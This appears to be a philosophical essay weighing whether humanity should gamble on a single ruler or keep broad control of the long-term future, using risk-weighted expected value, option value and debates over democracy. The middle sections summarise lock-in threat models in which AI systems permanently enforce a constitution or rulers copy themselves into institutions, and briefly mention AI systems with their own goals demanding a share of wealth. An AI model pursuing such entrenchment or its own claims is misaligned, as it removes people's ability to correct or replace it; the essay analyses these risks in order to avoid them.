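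If there is a limit to how good the future can be but none to how bad, tiny chances of disaster dominate its expected value. On one such view in *Beyond Existential Risk*, humanity's survival is bad in expectation if there is more than a one-in-10²² chance that someone will fill every reachable star system with suffering. No ruler or large population could keep the chance that low.

### Wanting to make a difference

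Some people are cautious about the difference they make rather than about how the world turns out. They would rather do a little good for certain than devote their lives to a cause they probably won't affect. Suppose a million people could work to prevent a dictatorship, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping it. Together they would have a 63% chance of success, but none of them would try if each wanted to avoid a wasted life.

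People who are cautious about their own effect may also turn down an improvement that adds no risk to the world. Suppose A and B are competing to become ruler. One would produce a future worth 50 and the other a future worth 0, but nobody knows which. A is about to win. A campaigner could put B in power instead, and the switch itself would add 1 to the value of the future. The world would then have an even chance of 51 or 1 instead of 50 or 0. But the campaigner would have an even chance of making things better by 51 or worse by 49, and might refuse to act for fear of being responsible for the loss.

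This attitude is a poor guide to who should control the future, because everyone else has to live with the outcome and the campaigner's share of responsibility matters little to them. It may suit a choice that mostly affects the person making it, such as a hobby.

### Choosing for everyone

Unlike Sheila, someone who bets on a ruler takes risks on behalf of everyone. Buchak gives the example of an acquaintance with a sore shoulder. Heat will cure a spasm but cause intense pain if the problem is a pulled muscle. Ice is safer but less effective. You might reasonably use heat on your own shoulder, but without knowing what your acquaintance would choose, you should use ice. Buchak concludes that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak applies a similar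 principle to climate policy, giving extra weight to the worse possibilities for future people without ignoring the better ones.

Buchak also uses this principle to judge inequality. Suppose people choose a society from behind a veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being anyone in it. Under a ruler, 10% of people would certainly have lives worth −40, 60% lives worth 20 and 30% lives worth 100. Under broad control, everyone would have a life worth 30. A person behind the veil who considers the ruler's society faces the original gamble. If squaring probabilities is the most cautious reasonable attitude, that society is worth 15.8 and everyone should choose broad control, even though average wellbeing would be higher under the ruler.

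Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) questions the assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* argues that Buchak's approach recommends some choices that go against everyone's preferences and others that are guaranteed to make the distribution worse.

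Pettigrew thinks Buchak's default gives the most cautious people too much power. If we had to avoid every risk that some reasonable person would reject, governments could not build nuclear power stations. Pettigrew prefers to combine the attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the cautious ones. In Pettigrew's example, eight roped climbers face a dangerous route to a summit. Five want to continue, three want to turn back, and their leader can't consult them. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

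One way to combine attitudes is to average people's weighting functions, which also averages the values they place on the ruler. If three eighths of a population square probabilities and the rest use expected value, the ruler is worth 29.7, so the population should narrowly refuse even with everyone weighted equally. If the rest take square roots of probabilities, the ruler is worth 43.9, and the population should refuse only if the cautious attitude gets more than 68% of the total weight.

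People can also reasonably disagree about probabilities. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) argues that utilitarians already face a similar problem when a choice affects people with different but rational beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of a terrible ruler at 20% instead of 10% gives the ruler an expected value of 29.3 and refuses the bet even without any aversion to risk.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should matter in most of these cases. They see no principled reason to give complaints about recklessness more weight than complaints about excessive caution, and a population that turns down the ruler loses a 30% chance of the best future. They also think the lead climber has a simpler reason to turn back, which is that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without their consent. This explains why a doctor may perform a risky operation on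 a patient who has agreed to it. It also explains why it is fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since at worst the friend wins nothing.

Consent matters to the bet on a ruler. Suppose the terrible outcome were impossible, and the ruler would produce a future worth 20 with probability 0.7 or 100 with probability 0.3. A person who squares probabilities would value this bet at 27.2 and still refuse it. But if a future worth 20 gives everyone a good life, an objection based on harm is much weaker.

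A complete ban on imposing risks without consent would be unworkable, since even driving a car endangers strangers. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Drivers and pedestrians can accept such a system because most people both impose risks and gain from being allowed to. A takeover is harder to justify this way, because the ruler imposes a risk on everyone else that nobody can impose in return. A fair referendum would help, but some people would vote against the ruler, and most of the people affected would not have been born yet.

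Future people's attitudes to risk are also hard to respect, because different controllers would lead to different people existing. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine parents choosing between a quiet suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, and a hectic city, where a different child would grow up adventurous. Either child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, but the suburban child's life would be slightly better in both cases. If the parents judge each option by the attitude of the child it would produce, they should choose the city, even though its outcomes are slightly worse. By the same logic, a ruler could justify almost any gamble by raising a population that loves risk.

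Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known way of combining people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the choice affects who will exist. If this is right, the case for caution on behalf of distant generations must rest on something other than their attitudes to risk, such as the view that suffering matters more than happiness.

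### Hedging across moral theories

The probabilities in the ruler example could describe uncertainty about ethics as well as about the ruler's character. A ruler who spends every galaxy on artificial bliss may be excellent on one moral theory and terrible on another, and nobody may ever find out which theory is right. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) argues that when the theories measure value on comparable scales, people should treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty and average each option's value across the theories, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be right.

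Suppose theories A and B are equally plausible, and each has supporters who could rule alone or divide the resources equally:

| Arrangement | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters rule | 100 | −40 | 30 |
| B's supporters rule | −40 | 100 | 30 |
| They divide the resources | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| They divide the resources and trade | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Dividing control is a hedge, because it guarantees 30 whichever theory is right. Without trade, it doesn't raise the average, so someone who maximises expected value has no reason to prefer it. Someone who squares probabilities values rule by either group at −5, and so strongly prefers division. Both favour trade, because it raises the average without adding risk.

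Confidence in one theory weakens the case for hedging. Without trade, someone who maximises expected value should let A's supporters rule alone as soon as A seems more likely than B. Someone who squares probabilities should wait until they are about 71% confident in A. If trade raises the value of division to 60, the required confidence rises to 71% for the first person and 85% for the second.

These results assume that the theories have equal amounts at stake. If theory B puts the value of rule by A's supporters at −4,000 instead of −40, someone who maximises expected value has to be about 97% confident in A before choosing A's supporters over B's. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, warns that averaging across theories is fanatical because an unlikely theory can dominate a decision if it implies that enormous value is at stake.

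Hedging also helps only the theories that some controllers hold. If all the controllers support A or B and the right theory is a third one, dividing the resources may protect nothing of value. To hedge better, a population would have to reserve some resources for views that few or none of its members hold, and most voters would probably consider that a waste.

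## What changes when the choice cannot be undone

Anyone deciding whether to gamble on one ruler also needs to know whether people can remove that ruler if things go badly. Suppose half of all possible rulers are good and make each period of their rule worth 1, while the other half are bad and make it worth −1. If one ruler is chosen at random and rules permanently, each period has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

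Now suppose people can dismiss a ruler and draw another at random. In each period, they dismiss a bad ruler with probability 0.5 and a good one, by mistake, with probability 0.1. Bad rulers then last two periods on average and good ones last ten. Each draw is equally likely to produce either kind, so good rulers hold power five sixths of the time. The average value per period is 5/6 − 1/6 ≈ 0.67. Over a thousand periods, the standard deviation of that average is only about 0.06.

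The people in this example do better than before only because they keep good rulers longer than bad ones, not because they choose better rulers. If b is the chance of dismissing a bad ruler in any period and g is the chance of dismissing a good one, the long-run average is (b − g)/(b + g). When b is 0.3 and g is 0.2, the average is 0.2. When b and g are equal, the average is 0, however often rulers are replaced. Death removes good and bad rulers alike, so it shortens the worst reigns without raising the average.

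When people can dismiss rulers, it helps if rulers vary more in how good they are. If rulers were worth 2 or −2 instead of 1 or −1, a randomly chosen ruler who could never be dismissed would still be worth 0 on average, but the average with dismissals would double to 1.33.

The advantage may disappear if rulers can make themselves permanent. Suppose a good ruler has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so in each period, and a bad ruler has a one-in-200 chance. Bad rulers hold power for only a sixth of the time, but they entrench themselves five times as fast, so the first permanent ruler is equally likely to be good or bad. That ruler appears after 600 periods on average. From then on the expected value is 0 again, and in a long enough future the earlier advantage adds little to the total.

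| How often bad rulers entrench themselves, relative to good ones | Chance that the permanent ruler is good | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 83% | 0.66 |
| 5 times as often | 50% | 0 |
| 10 times as often | 34% | −0.33 |
| 20 times as often | 20% | −0.59 |

Halving both chances in the original example would double the wait for a permanent ruler without changing the odds. Nobody knows the real ratio of the two chances, but it is probably above one, since a person who has scruples about taking power is likely to have them about keeping it too.

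### The value of waiting

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when they asked how planners should decide whether to destroy something they could not restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, independently developed the idea that economists now call option value, or quasi-option value.

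Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which is permanent, or wait until the second period, when the benefits of developing and preserving it will be known. Let D be the second-period benefit if the land is developed and P the benefit if it is not. A planner who waits can pick whichever turns out to be larger. The option value is

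E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is what the planner can expect after learning which is larger, and the second is what the planner can expect from choosing without that knowledge. By Jensen's inequality, the difference is never negative.

The same calculation applies to a permanent ruler. Suppose broad control is worth 0.3 in each period, and a candidate for ruler is equally likely to be worth 1 or −0.2. The candidate's average is 0.4, so someone who maximises expected value and expects to learn nothing more should appoint the candidate at once. But suppose everyone will know by the second period which kind of ruler the candidate would be:

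| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the candidate now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wait, then decide with full knowledge | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then appoint the candidate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A population that waits has an even chance of appointing a ruler worth 1 and an even chance of keeping broad control, worth 0.3, so the second period is worth 0.65 on average. If the population appoints a ruler immediately, that period is worth 0.4 on average, so the option value of waiting is 0.65 − 0.4 = 0.25. This calculation doesn't assume risk aversion, so even people who would take the bet on a ruler have a reason to delay it. If the second period stands for the rest of the long-term future, the 0.1 lost by waiting is trivial.

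Waiting has no benefit if people learn nothing (last row). The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn as necessary conditions for option value. If the evidence about the candidate is right only 80% of the time, the option value falls to 0.13. At 60% it is 0.01, and below about 58% it is zero, because the candidate would still look better than broad control even after discouraging evidence.

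I doubt that evidence about a future ruler would be very accurate. Easterly and Pennings found that past leaders' records are weak evidence of how well they governed, and a candidate who still needs other people's support may behave quite differently once they no longer need it. Waiting might teach people more about ethics, or about how well broad control works, than about anyone's character.

Waiting also has drawbacks. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that it often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means missing the chance altogether. Suppose that appointing the candidate now would prevent a risk of extinction between the two periods. If the periods are equally long, waiting is still better when that risk is below 23%. If the second period is vastly longer, the limit rises to about 38%.

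In the two-period model, the choice is all or nothing, but a population could also hand over power gradually. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning more should make people commit less today in more cases than economists had generally recognised. This can fail to hold when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

### How control could become permanent

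No past ruler's control lasted very long, and people who study the long-term future often expect the effects of present choices to fade. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot.

The essay takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if people had good reason to be uncertain about its long-run form before then, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. For example, a ruler's values might keep developing, but only towards a few possible conclusions.

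The main mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in* is an institution that AI systems run. Suppose a world government wants a constitution to last forever. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it, then makes every police and military robot obey the constitution and refer disputes to that system. It stores copies of the system in many places so no accident can destroy them all. If the working copies learn and change over the centuries, the government can reload the original and use it to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

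The method works only if developers can give an AI system a precise goal. They can't yet do this reliably, so a government that tried too early might give the system a permanent goal that nobody had chosen.

Rulers could also make themselves permanent. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who did not want to live forever could instead choose the values of the next generation. A government that designed its citizens to love it wouldn't need to spy on them, because they would never rebel.

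Long-lasting regimes would also face fewer surprises. Once a civilisation has invented nearly everything it can, no new technology will upset the balance of power. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

A ruler doesn't need all of these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can hold power for only ten years but use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in the first stage, and each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If they halve the risk at every stage, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, they have only a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000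 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the value of the future, and he attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. If he is right, much of the bet on who controls the future could be settled within the lifetimes of people alive today.

### Whether broad control keeps more options open

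*How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy among the main ways to keep humanity's options open. The argument is that a population that shares control broadly can later choose to concentrate it, but may be unable to take it back from a ruler. If so, broad control, like the undeveloped land in Fisher's model, has an option value that concentrated control lacks.

Forethought acknowledges that a dictator might give power back but considers it unlikely, because many dictators would want to entrench themselves.

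Even if some rulers did return power, they might not be the ones whose rule most needed to end. Suppose a good ruler is worth 1, a bad ruler is worth −1, both are equally likely, and broad control is worth 0.3. If every good ruler returned power and every bad one kept it, the expected value of appointing a ruler would drop from 0 to −0.35. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes a similar point about extinction. The inhabitants of the worst futures would probably lack the power or the will to end humanity, which weakens the argument that humanity should survive for now because it could choose to end itself later if the future looked bad.

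Another objection is that a large population can also make permanent mistakes. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, it could stop once parents can choose their children's values. If parents in a slave-owning society could have done this, many would probably have made their children approve of slavery, even without a dictator telling them to.

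Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubting their religion, and others might do something similar because their neighbours expected it. Countries could sign treaties that AI systems would enforce forever. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever first settles them could keep them indefinitely, so even a fair-minded population could make a lasting mistake when it divided them up.

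Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. A population could therefore face that decision soon after developing the technology.

One safeguard is to put an end date on major decisions. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. This helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill recommends similar arrangements for the rights of AI systems and the ownership of space. But a population may need permanent rules for changing its decisions, or it could lose the ability to revise them. If the right to vote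 had an end date, for example, a would-be ruler would have a regular opportunity to abolish elections.

The asymmetry also creates a problem for broad control, which keeps options open only as long as nobody can make an irreversible choice for everyone else. If a population can always slide into permanent dictatorship and can never leave it, even a small risk adds up. A 1% chance per century becomes a 63% chance over 10,000 years. MacAskill warns that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labour.

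### Whether liberal democracy can prevent lock-in

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that people who worry about the long-term future pay too little attention to institutions. It compares them to Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism but didn't foresee that markets and democratic governments would adapt to those dangers. Goldstein and Salib think markets under democratic government are the best way to run even a civilisation that spans many galaxies.

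Goldstein and Salib reply that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed, so the crucial question is how one could arise. Regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist partly to prevent that. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why groups that share power would agree to create an institution that could permanently end the sharing. If these groups want to bind themselves, they can already use contracts and laws, which need not last forever.

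I find this persuasive about a world in which many groups have to consent, but less so about a coup, which doesn't need their consent. MacAskill also expects rapid AI progress to turn one country's small lead into a decisive advantage, which could make that country dominant even if no other country agreed. Some forms of lock-in don't require a dominant institution. A country could make its constitution permanent within its borders, and parents could make their values permanent one family at a time.

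The reply also depends on whether governments will still need their citizens. Some writers fear that a state that lives off taxes on AI will ignore its people, as some oil-rich states do. Goldstein and Salib answer that those states own the oil and need only a few workers to extract it. They argue that if citizens own the AI systems, the government still needs their cooperation, and they can refuse to pay taxes or threaten to halt production, as striking workers do. But they also argue that a democracy could easily expropriate a single company that owned all AI labour. A government with an army of loyal robots might expropriate everyone else just as easily.

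Leaders might still fear a revolt. Goldstein and Salib point out that cheap new weapons could make ordinary people more dangerous to a government, and that AI systems with goals of their own might demand a share of its wealth. These threats could give leaders a reason to share power, but also a reason to entrench themselves quickly.

Goldstein and Salib are less worried than MacAskill about who first claims the stars. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, because owners trade, rivals invent substitutes and governments break up monopolies. They argue that people who always want more galaxies could also gain from trade. If one civilisation specialised in propulsion and another in computing, both could expand sooner and reach galaxies that a delay would put out of reach. Trade would make every owner richer,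 but it wouldn't necessarily improve their values. And the US government could break up Standard Oil because the company had no way to resist, whereas an owner who could defend a star system against any attacker might refuse to comply.

Goldstein and Salib reject a gamble on good rulers. In their example, a small group with good morals could try to seize power and create a society worth 50% of the maximum, with a 20% chance of success. A liberal society would be certain to achieve 45%. If failure is worth nothing, the gamble has an expected value of 10%, so they prefer the liberal society. They add that liberalism would still be the best choice if it achieved only 10% and no alternative did better. But the gamble in their example also has an expected value of 10%, so the liberal society would then be better only if failed takeovers are worse than nothing. If failed takeovers are worth −10%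 on average, the gamble's expected value falls to 2%.

Goldstein and Salib also question how a population could wait before making permanent decisions. Toby Ord and MacAskill have each proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would become safe from catastrophe and then spend perhaps centuries working out what a good future would be. At 3% annual growth, the economy would grow roughly 360-fold in 200 years. Preventing change on that scale might require bans on growth, AI development and space settlement, and someone would have to enforce them. A population might therefore have to concentrate power to keep its options open.

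### Errors that voters cannot see

The philosopher Karl Popper valued democracy because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Goldstein and Salib build on this argument. Voters can correct errors even if, as critics of democracy often complain, they know little about policy. They only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to matter more in the far future, when policy will be more uncertain and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for much longer.

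Popper's argument requires only that voters dismiss bad rulers more often than good ones. That is a modest requirement when the voters themselves are suffering, but it is harder to meet when the victims are animals, digital minds or people who don't exist yet.

Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, describe how politicians who want to win the next election can offer voters benefits now and leave the costs to people who can't yet vote. Porter and Gibbons don't claim to know that another system would do better. They propose "political experimentalism", which would allow societies to try at least some undemocratic systems and see which work best. But a society can learn from an experiment only if it can end the experiment, so this argument doesn't support trying a permanent ruler.

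Suppose each ruler treats voters either well or badly, and does the same with animals. Good treatment is worth 1 and bad treatment is worth −1. Voters notice only how a ruler treats them, and they dismiss rulers at the same rates as before. If the two kinds of treatment are unrelated, voters get an average of 0.67 and animals get 0. Replacing rulers still helps prevent a permanently terrible outcome for animals, but it doesn't improve their average.

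Animals do worse than that if what pleases voters harms animals, as cheap meat often does. Suppose 70% of rulers who treat voters well treat animals badly, and 70% of those who treat voters badly treat animals well. Animals' average then falls to −0.27, because voters keep the rulers who harm animals in power longer. The average would be 0 under a single permanent ruler drawn at random. Democracy can therefore correct errors in how voters are treated while making errors in how everyone else is treated more common.

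One solution is to give the victims a vote. Chickens cannot vote, and letting digital minds vote creates new problems. Goldstein and Salib note that if every AI system had a vote, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of voters who shared their preferences. They suggest capping AI systems' total share of the vote or limiting how fast they can reproduce. They would also consider excluding systems that merely do what their owners want. But voting would not reveal the mistreatment of digital minds that never complain.

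Public debate may work better, because some voters care about others. Goldstein and Salib argue that people can't easily hide from moral arguments forever. People who isolate themselves to avoid uncomfortable ideas give up the chance to spread their own, and those who try to persuade strangers risk hearing a good reply. If open discussion favours the truth, better values should gradually spread. However, most people can avoid thinking about farm animals with little effort and without isolating themselves.

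Error correction also fails when the first error cannot be reversed. Porter and Gibbons point out that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to see which political system handles it best. The same is true of a decision that fixes the values of every later generation. Voters who could detect such a mistake only from its results would detect it too late to reverse it, and the people it harmed most might not exist until after that point.
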